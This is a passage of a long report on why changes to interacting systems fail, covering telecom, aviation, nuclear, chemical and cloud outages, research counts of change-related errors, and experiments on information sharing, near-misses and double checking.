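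The outage was most dangerous for people trying to call 9-1-1. A phone that finds no signal will normally look for another company's network to make an emergency call. But Rogers' radio masts were still working, so many phones stayed connected to them and their emergency calls failed. Some calls succeeded over older 2G and 3G equipment when the core briefly recovered, and some newer phones switched networks by themselves. Other customers might have reached a working network by removing their SIM cards, but Rogers did not tell them this. Rogers also could not deliver public emergency alerts to its mobile customers. The organisation that distributes those alerts learned of the outage from the news and had to ask Rogers about it.

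Since then, Rogers has built a separate management network, bought backup connections from other companies and given its incident staff phones that work on rival networks. It is also splitting its core network in two, one for mobile and one for fixed lines. Xona Partners noted that this protects customers only if Rogers does not make similar upgrades to both at once. Rogers has considered letting each core back up the other, which would help in some failures but would reconnect them.

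### The missing diversion at Optus

The Rogers outage was obvious because everything failed. Optus had a less obvious failure on 18 September 2025, during an upgrade to a *firewall*, a device that controls which traffic may pass. For about 14 hours, many customers in South Australia, Western Australia and the Northern Territory could not reach Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, although their ordinary calls still worked. Kerry Schott, who conducted an independent review for Optus's board, put the number of failed emergency calls at 455.

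The established procedure began by diverting calls away from the equipment that engineers were about to work on, but this time nobody diverted them. The upgrade blocked the emergency calls, and Optus's alarms did not reveal the problem because most other traffic flowed normally. A test call to Triple Zero at the end of the job would have been an easy way to find it.

Customers discovered the fault when they could not reach Triple Zero. Several telephoned Optus's call centre to report it, but the staff did not pass the complaints to anyone who could link them to the firewall upgrade. A call-centre worker would take one such report for a fault in one phone. An engineer who knew about that night's upgrade might have recognised the cause from the first complaint, so the call centre needed a rule that any report of a failed emergency call goes straight to the network team.

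It is harder to say how many people died because of the outage. At one point, four deaths had been publicly linked to it. South Australian police then said the outage was unlikely to have contributed to one of them, an infant's, because the grandmother had immediately called from another phone. If someone died after a failed call, help may have come late, but whether earlier help would have saved them is a medical question for the coroners.

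### The router at El Dorado

The US air traffic system had a network failure on 13 November 2026. The FAA halted departures nationwide from 3:54 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time because its communications and radar feeds had become unstable, according to IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*. AVweb's *Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage* reports that the failure affected 17 of the FAA's 22 en route control centres while about 3,500 aircraft were in the air. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, and every aircraft landed safely. Over three days, the failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*.

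L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, had been installing new equipment at a small radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy explained that the FAA had to move to fibre there because the telephone company was retiring the copper line (KUAF, *El Dorado router upgrade blamed for nationwide ground stop*, 2026).

FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports how FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford described the installation to a House subcommittee on 1 December. A technician tried to install the device on 21 October, failed and suspended the work. He returned on 13 November and again had difficulty, not knowing that a fault in the fibre line was preventing the router from configuring itself properly. "He ultimately forced it through," Bedford said. This caused a flood of signals over a backup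 copper line, which spread through the network.

In its statement of 30 November, L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, compounded by the move from copper to fibre, and said that it had asked the router manufacturer to modify its software. HPE, which owns the maker of the newly installed device, denied that the device had failed. It said the device had performed "exactly as it was configured" and that the requested software update was for another manufacturer's router (Burke, 2026).

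These accounts are more compatible than they seem, because a device can follow its settings exactly, over a faulty line, and produce traffic that older equipment cannot handle. Each organisation has described the part of that sequence it is least responsible for. Bedford's version came from a preliminary analysis that the FAA was still evaluating, so the division of blame could change. All the organisations agree that the flooding resulted from upgrade work.

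The role of a second site, a radar installation in Amarillo, Texas, is harder to explain. L3Harris had replaced the equipment there about three weeks earlier, apparently without trouble. Duffy said the Amarillo equipment also began flooding the network when the El Dorado router was activated. Blocking both sites restored stability. If his account is right, the earlier job had left a hazard that appeared only when a later job created the conditions for it. A list of open jobs, which might have prevented the drain-down at Wolf Creek, would not have helped here, because the Amarillo job was already closed. Finding the hazard would have required testing the new devices with each other and with the old ones on an unstable line.

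That test matters more as the programme grows. L3Harris had installed 400 upgraded routers but only 69 were operating, and the full transition covers more than 3,600. The FAA disabled the suspect function on about 60 routers, paused new installations and said it would reconsider the timing of routine maintenance at remote sites. Working at night would strand fewer passengers, but the technician also needed a rule to return the job to the engineers after a second failed attempt. His difficulty was the best available warning that conditions differed from the plan, as the drop in reactor power had been at Chernobyl.

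### Which outages came from patches

Several other organisations had outages in the same week or the next, among them Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, United Airlines and the US National Security Agency (NSA). Commentators soon suggested that the outages had a common cause: AI models were finding software flaws faster than before, and companies were breaking their own systems in the rush to install *patches*, the updates that fix such flaws. The evidence for this varies considerably from case to case.

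The evidence that patches caused the outages is strongest for the banks and the NSA. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), in *Fortune*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, linked botched patches to the NSA outage and to "banking outages". The article also cites a *Washington Sun* report that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress that AI-driven patches were to blame. If so, the organisations themselves accept the explanation. But it reached the public second-hand, with no details of which patch broke which system, and the phrase "banking outages" does not establish that all three banks had the same problem. A patch is a credible cause of the Chase outage, but there is still no published technical account.

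The evidence that a rushed patch caused Microsoft's outage is weaker. According to Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attributed the outage to a "perfect storm" of events that set off a "latent bug" in the company's internal infrastructure. He also said that AI tools were finding flaws so quickly that Microsoft had to deploy fixes immediately, with less testing than in the past. Nadella may have meant that one of these fixes set off the bug, but he does not say so in Barmann's account, and a latent bug can have many triggers.

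The link between United's outage and hurried patching is only an inference. Barmann includes the airline in a list of outages that "all seem to be part of a pattern" of such patching, but gives no statement from United or other evidence about the cause. The FAA ground stop was caused by an upgrade to replace an old copper line, and none of the organisations involved has connected it with a flaw found by AI, so it does not belong in the pattern.

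Companies are under pressure to patch quickly, whatever caused each outage. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model, according to a CNBC report that Forlini cites. Companies that once saved patches for a quiet weekend night now install some of them midweek. Waiting is also risky, because attackers can use the same kind of AI tools to find a flaw before the company has fixed it. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance therefore regards some disruption as necessary, and compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs.

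His comparison is fair for a single urgent flaw in a system exposed to the internet. It does not justify treating every patch as equally urgent, or installing patches in large batches, which would make it hard to find the change to reverse, as it was at Rogers. A bank can install an urgent patch on a few machines first and watch the services that depend on them before continuing. This takes hours rather than weeks, and leaves fewer possible causes to check if something breaks.

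Somebody still has to know which services to watch. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, was speaking generally when he told *Fortune* that whoever approves a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". PG&E's controllers were in much the same position when they approved the clearance for Milpitas. In both the banking and the NSA reports, AI found the flaws and installing the fixes caused the failures. An AI agent altering a live system itself is a different problem. An AI tool that reports a flaw could at least be required to list the systems that use the faulty code, so that the approver can check them.

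## Event counts, surveys and field studies of change control

Accident investigations explain how control of a change failed, but they can't show how often this happens, because investigators choose cases that ended badly. Researchers have tried to find out by counting errors across many events, surveying companies and interviewing people at work. Their results suggest that faulty changes and poorly coordinated work are common among serious failures, but don't give the probability that a particular change will go wrong.

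### Human errors in 37 nuclear events

One of the most detailed counts is the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (2002). A team at a national laboratory in Idaho examined events at American plants, nearly all from 1992 to 1997. According to an earlier analysis, most of these events had at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to reactor core damage, given what had already failed. The team began with 48 events and dropped 11 in which human error had played no part. For the other 37, specialists in plant systems, human factors and operations read the official reports and agreed on a category for each error.

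They found 270 errors. Of these, 220 were *latent*: people made them before the event, and their effects stayed hidden until it happened. The other 50 were *active*, which means they started the event or occurred during the response.

| Category | Errors | Share of the 37 events |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 72 | 54% |
| Design and design changes | 70 | 81% |
| Maintenance and work control | 58 | 76% |
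| Failure to correct known problems | 33 | 41% |
| Procedures | 26 | 38% |
| Management and supervision | 11 | 30% |

The ratio of latent to active errors partly reflects how people investigate. A crew has only a short time to make active errors, while an investigator can find latent errors from years of design and maintenance. Still, every event involved latent errors, so better performance in the control room would have left much of the problem in place.

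The 81% for design includes faults in the original design, so it is not the share of events that modifications caused. The percentages also leave out the 11 dropped events. With those included, design errors still appeared in a majority of events (about 30 of 48, or 63%), as did maintenance and work-control errors (about 28, or 58%).

The study had no category for conflicting jobs or for changes to one system that disable another, but several of its events fit one of these descriptions. At Beaver Valley in 1993, a maintenance crew accidentally applied 125 volts in the switchyard. Ten breakers opened, and Unit 1 lost its electrical load. The operations staff had not been included in planning the work. At Oconee in 1992, staff at the hydroelectric station that provided the reactors' emergency power took actions that affected the supply without telling Oconee's control room.

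The team estimated that the most dangerous event was at Wolf Creek in January 1996, with roughly a 1 in 200 chance of core damage. Slushy ice blocked the screens on a water intake that many safety systems relied on. Engineers had designed the warming line badly and had not verified their assumptions about ice. The team linked seven errors to the initial upset and to 12 further failures in its risk model, including those of emergency pumps and diesel generators. These few errors had wide effects because the systems shared a water supply.

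The 1994 drain-down at the same plant is also among the 37, but it has no such estimate. The team could calculate the risk for only 23 events, partly because its models included little about reactors that were not at full power. This gap matters because plants do much of their maintenance during shutdowns.

The NRC study also estimated how much of the added risk came from human error. Its summary gives an average of 62%, but the values in its table of 23 events average about 92%. Neither figure deserves much weight, because the team asked several yes-or-no questions about each failed component and attributed the whole failure to people if any answer was yes.

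### Counting chemical accidents

Failures of management of change are harder to count in the chemical industry because few accidents are investigated thoroughly enough to find them. According to a US Government Accountability Office appraisal reported in CHEManager (2014), the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) received notice of 920 accidents in 2007, 35 of them fatal, and investigated one. The board replied that it lacked the resources to investigate more than a small percentage. Blair (2004) identified inadequate management systems as a common thread in the board's investigations. This finding is plausible, but it is weak evidence about the hundreds of other accidents because the board chose which ones to investigate.

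EU Monitor's *Report on the application in the Member States of Directive 96/82/EC* (2017), which reproduces a European Commission report, lists 490 accidents in the EU's accident database between 2000 and 2014, of which 421 met the legal definition of a major accident. The number of major accidents stayed fairly stable while the number of regulated sites grew, so the rate per site fell. This doesn't show that changes became safer, because the rate is per site, not per change. Sites may have controlled their changes better, made fewer of them, or become safer for some unrelated reason.

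Even with complete files, anyone counting failures of change control would have to decide what qualifies as one. CSB's *Management of Change* (2001), a bulletin about two accidents in 1998, advised companies to review departures from normal operation as well as planned changes. By that standard, a crew that improvises during a start-up has made a change, and a count limited to engineering modifications would miss it.

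A fatal leak at Honeywell's plant in Geismar, Louisiana, is also difficult to classify, because it could fairly be called either a failure of change control or deferred maintenance. Safety+Health's *Safety board urges chemical industry to follow through on corrective actions* reports that the plant had known since 2007 that a gasket material was prone to corrosion. The plant carried out management-of-change evaluations, then chose to wait until future maintenance or until the gaskets failed. One gasket failed during a start-up, and hydrogen fluoride sprayed a worker.

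Opening the wrong equipment is easier to recognise. Chemical Processing's *CSB issues new incident reports final findings on Pemex Dow chemical releases* reports that the CSB's fourth volume of incident summaries covers 13 serious cases. In two of them, both in 2025, workers opened the wrong equipment during maintenance. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but both involved contract workers, as did the Deer Park incident the year before. Safety+Health's *Safety can't depend on a badge color* reports that a CSB board member responded by calling for stronger systems and training.

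### Failures between cloud systems

Cloud outages are easier to count because cloud companies publish accounts of many of them. In *Fail through the Cracks*, Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) looked for failures in which each system met its own specification but the systems did not work together. In one Google outage, a monitor that was no longer registered reported zero usage for a service that identifies users. A second system took this zero as the expected load and cut the service's resources, causing an outage that affected YouTube and Gmail.

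The researchers read 55 public incident reports. They sampled 20 recent reports each from Google and Microsoft and used all 15 of Amazon's published summaries. The reports were often vague, so the researchers used their own judgement in putting 11 of the 55 (20%) in this category. The median outage lasted 106 minutes, and eight of the 11 spread to other services. Even if the sample had been random, it is so small that the result would be consistent with a true share of about 12% to 32%.

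The public reports seldom explained the fault in detail, so Tang and colleagues turned to seven open-source programs that companies often run together. They found 1,428 reports of serious, resolved problems that named at least two of the programs, and drew 360 at random. Two people labelled each report independently, and a senior colleague helped to settle disagreements. They classed 120 (33%) as failures between systems. The paper's introduction gives 37%, which matches 39 of 105 problems in an older dataset the researchers used for comparison. Both samples consisted of problems that already seemed to involve more than one system, so neither figure can be applied to software failures in general.

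However, the definition excludes cases in which one system's breakdown causes another to fail, and cases in which two systems compete for the same hardware. The 20% figure for cloud outages is therefore probably too low for interactions in the wider sense.

Settings caused 30 of the 120 failures. In 18 of those 30, the software ignored a setting or replaced it with another, so a reviewer who only read the setting would have seen nothing wrong. Testing systems together is more likely to find such faults, but only 6% of the integration tests for Spark, one of the seven programs, included the systems it depends on. The researchers built a tool that tested Spark together with Hive, another of the programs, and found 15 new mismatches, nine of which the developers acknowledged.

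Later counts also show that settings matter. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) attributes most cloud outages to configuration errors, and an especially large majority of those that affect several regions. This makes sense, because a company can send a bad setting to every region, while a broken machine is in only one. But not every configuration error is a recent change, since somebody may have entered the setting years before it caused trouble.

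*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that engineers ended 8.9% of incidents by reversing a software deployment and 6.3% by reversing a configuration change. Recent changes probably caused at least these 15% of incidents, and perhaps considerably more, since engineers often correct a bad setting directly instead of restoring the old one.

*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) covers 150 incidents in services that combine AI models with other software. In 34% of them, a failure in one component grew as it passed through others. In 51%, the service produced wrong results while passing all its health checks. Such failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. By then, engineers may have made many more changes, which makes it harder to tell which one to undo.

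A larger collection of incident reports does not necessarily give a more representative count. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) contains 950 reports from five cloud systems, but 429 come from one company, Atlassian. Each company also decides what to publish.

### Approval boards and automatic checks

A count of failures cannot show whether approval prevents them. The best-known survey evidence comes from DORA, a software delivery research programme now part of Google. It found that organisations requiring approval from an outside board or a senior manager delivered software more slowly and had no fewer failed changes.

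The survey finding is a correlation between answers that people gave about their own organisations, most of which did nothing hazardous. Companies with fragile systems may be slow and also favour approval boards, and the boards may receive the riskiest changes. The finding is still a good reason to doubt that a distant committee catches much by reading a form. PG&E's control centre, for example, approved the Milpitas clearance even though its sequence of operations was blank. However, the survey is weak grounds for abandoning independent review at a chemical plant, where a mistake can kill people before anyone reverses it.

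Meta, which owns Facebook, relies heavily on measurements taken while it rolls out a change. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks every change to the code or settings of Meta's live services. A change typically goes to a small group of machines first. The system can compare these with machines that have not received the change, and it usually triggers a rollback if errors or load rise too far.

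False alarms were the main practical problem, because engineers learned to ignore checks that often raised them. Over a year, Meta reduced its false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 random failures and found that the reported rate was only slightly too low. The engineers acknowledge that a company can also reduce false alarms by making its checks too lenient. They give no matching figure for harmful changes that the checks missed, so it is hard to judge how much safer the system became.

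According to KL and colleagues, the most damaging failures often cross from one service to another. A team's own measurements can look normal while a service that depends on its work is failing. Meta therefore searches past data for services whose measurements move together, and runs the checks for a service's critical dependencies as well as its own. This can reveal connections that the team making the change did not know about, but only if they appear in the data, and a connection to a backup that nobody has used may not. The method also needs changes that engineers can introduce gradually and reverse, so it would not suit a change like the Flixborough bypass.

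### A map of changes drawn before a fire

*A study about changes and their impact on industrial safety* (Le Coze, 2011) describes a rare opportunity to compare a forecast with an accident. Le Coze worked at INERIS, a French institute for industrial risks, and was studying a farmers' cooperative with about 65 grain silos. In October and November 2009, he spent three days asking managers and silo workers what had changed at the company. In February 2010, a few days before he was due to present his results, rapeseed in one silo overheated and caught fire. Nobody was hurt, and the company asked him to investigate.

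He had picked out four changes from the interviews:

- Tighter regulation had led the company to appoint a manager for safety, quality and the environment.
- A new managing director had reorganised the company and made three area managers responsible for safety.
- Young recruits had replaced half of the experienced silo operators within three years.
- Automation and larger trucks and barges had altered the work at the silos.

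Le Coze expected conflict between the safety manager and the area managers. He also worried that bad news would not reach the director, who had little experience of running silos. Both concerns proved correct. The safety manager had repeatedly complained about one area manager, and the director had threatened to dismiss her if she kept interfering. On the day of the fire, she wanted to empty the smouldering cell completely, but the director sided with the area manager, who wanted to save the good seed.

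Le Coze's interviews had missed other things that mattered just as much, including a shortage of staff. An inexperienced operator was looking after a silo that once had an experienced full-time worker, and his managers kept sending him elsewhere. Rapeseed is the most dangerous seed to store, and the company had previously kept it in a silo with automatic temperature readings, stronger fans and an experienced manager. Older operators used to object when managers wanted to store it in an unsuitable silo, but the new recruits did not. When a farmer pointed out that snow had melted on top of two cells, the operator turned on the fans, which probably fed the fire, and told nobody.

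Storing rapeseed in a different silo removed several protections at once, but it required no new equipment, so it would hardly have looked like a modification.

The study is encouraging, but it is a weak test of prediction. Le Coze tried to describe his forecasts as they had stood before the fire, but he wrote them up afterwards and judged for himself whether they had come true. The company was also not chosen at random, because its safety manager volunteered it after hearing him talk about the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. He later suspected that she had recognised her own company's problems. The director could have learned from his map that supervision was a concern, but not which silo to visit.

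The director at first blamed the fire on an operator who had not done his job and two managers who had not supervised him. Le Coze thought this explanation was correct but incomplete. An accident database could easily have recorded the fire the same way, with no mention of a change.

### The missing denominator

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts. Accident files contain the failures but rarely record how many similar changes went well. If 80% of accidents follow a change, changes may be dangerous, or the plant may be making changes 80% of the time.

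The same gap makes it hard to judge whether reviews work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a file contains 30 accidents after unreviewed changes and 10 after reviewed ones. If there were 90,000 unreviewed changes and 5,000 reviewed ones, the accident rates are 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 500, so reviewed changes led to accidents six times as often despite the lower count. That would not prove that review does harm, because companies send their most difficult changes to review. A fair comparison needs the total number of changes in each group, and the changes must be of similar difficulty.

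Some software studies examine routine changes as well as those linked to failures. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) compared changes made after incidents at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, with other changes there. The post-incident changes were 4.6 times as likely to alter server configuration. This suggests that configuration plays a large part in incidents, though engineers may also change it because protection is easiest to add there.

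*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) combined the records of 156 serious incidents over three months with each day's deployment schedule. Analysts can use such records to compare days with and without deployments, which they cannot do with an accident file.

Even complete records help only if the changes are alike, which the Rogers risk algorithm did not check. For disasters, the numbers required are also enormous. If *n* similar changes have all gone well, a standard approximation gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, at 95% confidence:

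upper limit ≈ 3 / *n*

To show in this way that a kind of change causes disaster less than once in 100,000 times, a company would need about 300,000 changes of that kind without a disaster. A large software company might make that many routine edits. No nuclear plant will ever run that many tests like the one at Chernobyl, so plant managers have to learn from smaller failures, including conflicting jobs that somebody notices in time, even though these are the failures a plant is least likely to record.

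## Experiments on shared information, repeated success and double checking

Experiments can show how often a given situation leads to failure, which accident files can't, because experimenters decide how many people face the situation and count every outcome. They can also change one thing, such as who knows what, and keep everything else the same. The drawback is that the tasks are simple and mistakes don't injure anyone.

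### When each person holds a different warning

Suppose an operator, an electrician and a contractor must decide whether to run a pump test tonight. All three know two reasons to go ahead, which are that the crew is on site and demand is low. Each also knows one reason to wait that the others don't. The operator knows that the standby pump is out of service, the electrician that the alarm panel will lose power, and the contractor that an isolation valve sticks. If every reason counts equally, each person sees two reasons for the test and one against, and favours going ahead. Together they have two reasons for and three against. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, because nobody can see the better option until the group combines what its members know.

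A meeting ought to solve this, but a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. If each person independently mentions any fact they know with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* people who know it will mention it is:

chance of mention = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.4, each reason to go ahead has a 78% chance of being mentioned, and each warning has a 40% chance. The group has only about a 6% chance of hearing all three warnings. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, which makes the warnings even less likely to come up.

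Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested this with 228 students at Miami University in Ohio. Groups of four chose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points, four bad and four neutral, and each rival had four good, four bad and eight neutral. In some groups, every student read the full descriptions. In the others, each student read all four of the best candidate's bad points but only two of his good ones. Each student got a different two, so the group as a whole still had his complete description.

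The best candidate won in 83% of the 18 fully informed groups but in only 18% of the 38 others, a lower rate than picking a name at random would give. The experimenters had told the students that their descriptions might differ, so the low rate was not due to students assuming that they had all read the same thing.

Discussion tended to strengthen the initial error. In the groups whose descriptions all favoured the same rival, 61% of students preferred him before discussion and 75% afterwards. Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to bring out more facts, so they gave other groups descriptions that split their members between the two rivals. These groups did no better. Only seven of the 38 partly informed groups chose the best candidate, and each of those seven had at least two members who had favoured him before discussion.

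The result has held up well. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years and estimated that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which every member had all the information. Paying people to choose well doesn't seem to solve the problem. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, paid participants for choosing the best candidate, and their groups still did worse than guessing.

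The original experiment was harder than most real meetings because the experimenters collected the descriptions before the discussion and the students had to argue from memory, whereas engineers can bring their drawings. But it was easier in that other students had already rated the facts as good or bad. An engineer may not recognise a fact as a warning. In the pump example, the electrician might think it safe to lose the alarm panel for an hour, and the operator might think it safe to run without a standby pump. They would notice the danger only if one of them heard what the other knew.

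The experiments also put everyone who holds a relevant fact in the same room. In the Merrimack Valley, the department that looked after the sensing lines did not have to attend the review, so better discussion among those present would not have revealed what that department knew.

If the right people attend, a chairman can probably help most by asking each of them what they know that the others might not. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of the groups' decisions depended only on how much of the unshared information they discussed.

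Appointing a devil's advocate, someone who must argue against the favoured option, is a less certain remedy. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that this led to better decisions than free discussion, but also to more personal conflict. The benefit may shrink when the profile is more deeply hidden. An advocate can argue against the reasons for running the pump test without learning about the sticking valve.

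### How people respond to a lucky escape

In this research, a *near-miss* is an event that ended well partly by chance. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) first asked people, including students and NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure. They rated the manager who had a near-miss about the same as the one who succeeded, and rated the manager who failed differently from both.

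In a second set of studies, participants chose each day's operations for a vehicle on a simulated mission, knowing that its wheels might be damaged. In one experiment, everyone received the same data about failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near-misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

The players felt safer after the vehicle survived, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley therefore found that the result did not fit well with the innocent explanation that the players had reasonably concluded the vehicle was tougher than they had thought. If the same thing happens at work, a team can take more risk while its probability estimate stays the same, so a form that records only the estimate may not reveal the team's complacency. At Rogers, the complacency was at least visible, since the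 official risk rating fell.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied how people respond to threats such as hurricanes. People took more risk when they saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not happen, and less when they saw it as one that almost happened. The same facts can support either view, so the wording of an incident report probably matters more than its writer realises.

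This may explain why *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) found a little extra caution instead of complacency. The paper combined seven experiments, including one registered replication, with a total of 841 undergraduates. Each student repeatedly chose a house in one of three villages. One was safe, one had small disasters fairly often, and one had rare disasters that struck nearly every house. After a near-miss, students could see the damaged houses near their own.

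The share of students who moved house rose by 8 percentage points after a near-miss in the village with small disasters and by 14 points in the other risky village. When a disaster hit their own house, the share rose by 45 and 53 points respectively. Disasters in other villages had no clear effect. The screen displayed the exact risk throughout, so a near-miss gave the students no new information about it, and their caution was a reaction to seeing damage nearby. Near-misses at a plant can't be expected to prompt even this much caution if their only trace is a line in a log.

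Risk-taking can also grow when nothing goes wrong. Haj-Ali, Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation*, had 160 people walk along a virtual plank several hundred feet above the ground. Each person had 15 turns of 20 seconds and could go as far as they liked. On average, they went further over the turns, while their anxiety and excitement declined. Those whose feelings faded faster tended to increase their risk faster.

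The participants may have become both less anxious and bolder because they increasingly believed, correctly, that a plank in a laboratory could not hurt them, so this does not prove that fading anxiety made them bolder. The researchers also had not preregistered their analysis. Still, the plank shows how a series of small extensions can feel like repetition. Every turn began at the same lift door, but a person who had safely walked two metres had not yet tested the third metre.

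### When past success is good evidence

A clean record is worth less if luck helped to produce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one test in ten leaves a tank connected to the wrong pipe, and that nine times out of ten somebody happens to notice before anything flows. The accident rate is then 1 in 100. The chance of getting through 100 tests without an accident is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A manager who counts only accidents could easily see 100 successes and miss about ten wrong connections, which are a good reason to fix the procedure.

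Now suppose the company moves the tests to the night shift, when fewer people are around and somebody notices only half the time. The accident rate rises to 1 in 20. The record is still clean and the tests are nominally the same, but most of the luck that protected the earlier tests is gone.

Before relying on earlier successes, a reviewer should therefore ask what made them succeed. If a lock stopped someone from opening the wrong valve, that is evidence that the lock works, and it will still be in place for the next job. But if a senior engineer noticed the unsupported pipe only by happening to walk past, as in Kletz's example, the review failed, and the plant should not count that job as a success.

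### What a second checker adds

The case for a second checker rests on simple multiplication. If each of two people misses 10% of errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1%:

share of errors missed = first checker's miss rate × second checker's miss rate

The second rate has to be the one for errors that the first checker missed. These are often harder to see, and the second checker may be relying on the same drawing or assumption as the first. If the second checker misses half of them, 5% of errors get through instead of 1%.

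People may also look less carefully when someone reliable has looked before them, which psychologists call *social loafing*. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked people to find defects on circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others checked boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. The robot was fairly reliable but missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five, and those working after the robot found 3.3.

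Both groups looked over almost all of each board and said that they had tried hard, but the people following the robot missed 34% of its errors, compared with 16% for those working alone. A supervisor watching them would have thought both groups were inspecting carefully. The second inspection was still useful because it caught most of what the robot had missed, but an estimate based on how well people performed alone would have overstated its value.

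*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reports that earlier experiments found no loafing when the partner was only moderately reliable, and that people sometimes worked harder to make up for a poor one. A good first check may therefore weaken the second, which is a reason to hide the first result until the second person has finished.

Hospitals have the most experience of double checking, because two nurses often check a dangerous drug before a patient receives it. An older study, cited in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one checker and 2.12 with two, a reduction of 29%. The researchers who ran the study doubted that so small a difference mattered much to patients. A second nurse who independently caught 80% of the errors the first nurse missed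 would have cut the rate to about 0.6.

Later evidence suggests why the benefit is small. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, describes observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most, the first nurse's words or actions influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. An audit of signatures would have shown high compliance without revealing that the checks were rarely independent.

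Some studies have found a clearer benefit. *Incidence and root causes of medication errors by anesthetists* cites an American randomised trial in which double-checked doses were significantly less likely to contain an error of any type. Another systematic review, summarised in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, found insufficient evidence that two checkers make fewer errors than one. The review noted that most of the comparisons either had not defined independent checking or had not measured whether nurses did it. The hospital research therefore provides a good deal of evidence about double checking as nurses usually practise it, but not much about independent checking.

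In an independent double check of a drug, the second nurse reads the original order and compares it with the prepared dose before hearing what the first nurse concluded. The equivalent for a plant modification would be for the second reviewer to work out which systems are affected, using the drawings and the proposed change, before seeing the planner's list. A reviewer who starts from that list can check every item on it and still miss a system the planner left out.

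### Trained crews and real stakes

Most of these participants were students, and the groups were usually made up of strangers who would never work together again. Familiarity probably helps. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale found in *Group composition and decision making* that when everyone had the same clues in a murder-mystery task, groups of strangers were most likely to identify the culprit, but when the clues were divided, groups that included people who knew each other did best. An established crew may therefore pool warnings better than the student experiments suggest. But the dangerous gaps in the accidents were mostly between crews or departments, whose members may hardly know each other.

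Professional training offers less protection against misreading near-misses. NASA staff judged the lucky manager much as students did, and Newswise reports that professional risk experts, like the general public, took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near-miss. Evidence from working life is less consistent. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* cites some studies in which farmers became more careful after a close call and others in which they became less careful.

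Managers seem to have some influence over whether near-misses are recognised. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of NASA's records. The study found that NASA recognised more events as near-misses when its leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the project's importance. It was not an experiment, so leaders who emphasise safety may also differ in other ways, such as giving their staff more time to report events.

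Fear of killing someone should make a checker more attentive than a student looking for faults on a circuit board. But production targets, a supervisor waiting for a signature and worry about looking foolish, none of which the student faces, could make the checker less attentive. A laboratory session is also too short to show how a checker behaves after signing the same form for ten years without finding anything wrong.

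Simulations at the workplace can narrow the gap. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff went through a mock drug administration that contained deliberate errors. They identified or avoided a median of six out of eight errors and hazards, but completed a median of only one of the seven steps in the double check. A plant could similarly put a few conflicting jobs into a practice set of permits and count how many its reviewers catch. The plant would know how many conflicts there were to find, although the reviewers would probably catch more than they do in routine work because they would know it was an exercise.

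## Theories of why changes to interacting systems escape control

After an accident, companies often add an approval, install a backup or separate the systems involved. Whether these measures help depends on why a change escaped control, and safety researchers have argued about that for forty years. Some think certain systems will have accidents however well people run them. Others have studied organisations that seem to run such systems safely. Still others blame missing controls or a gradual loss of caution.

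### Perrow's normal accidents

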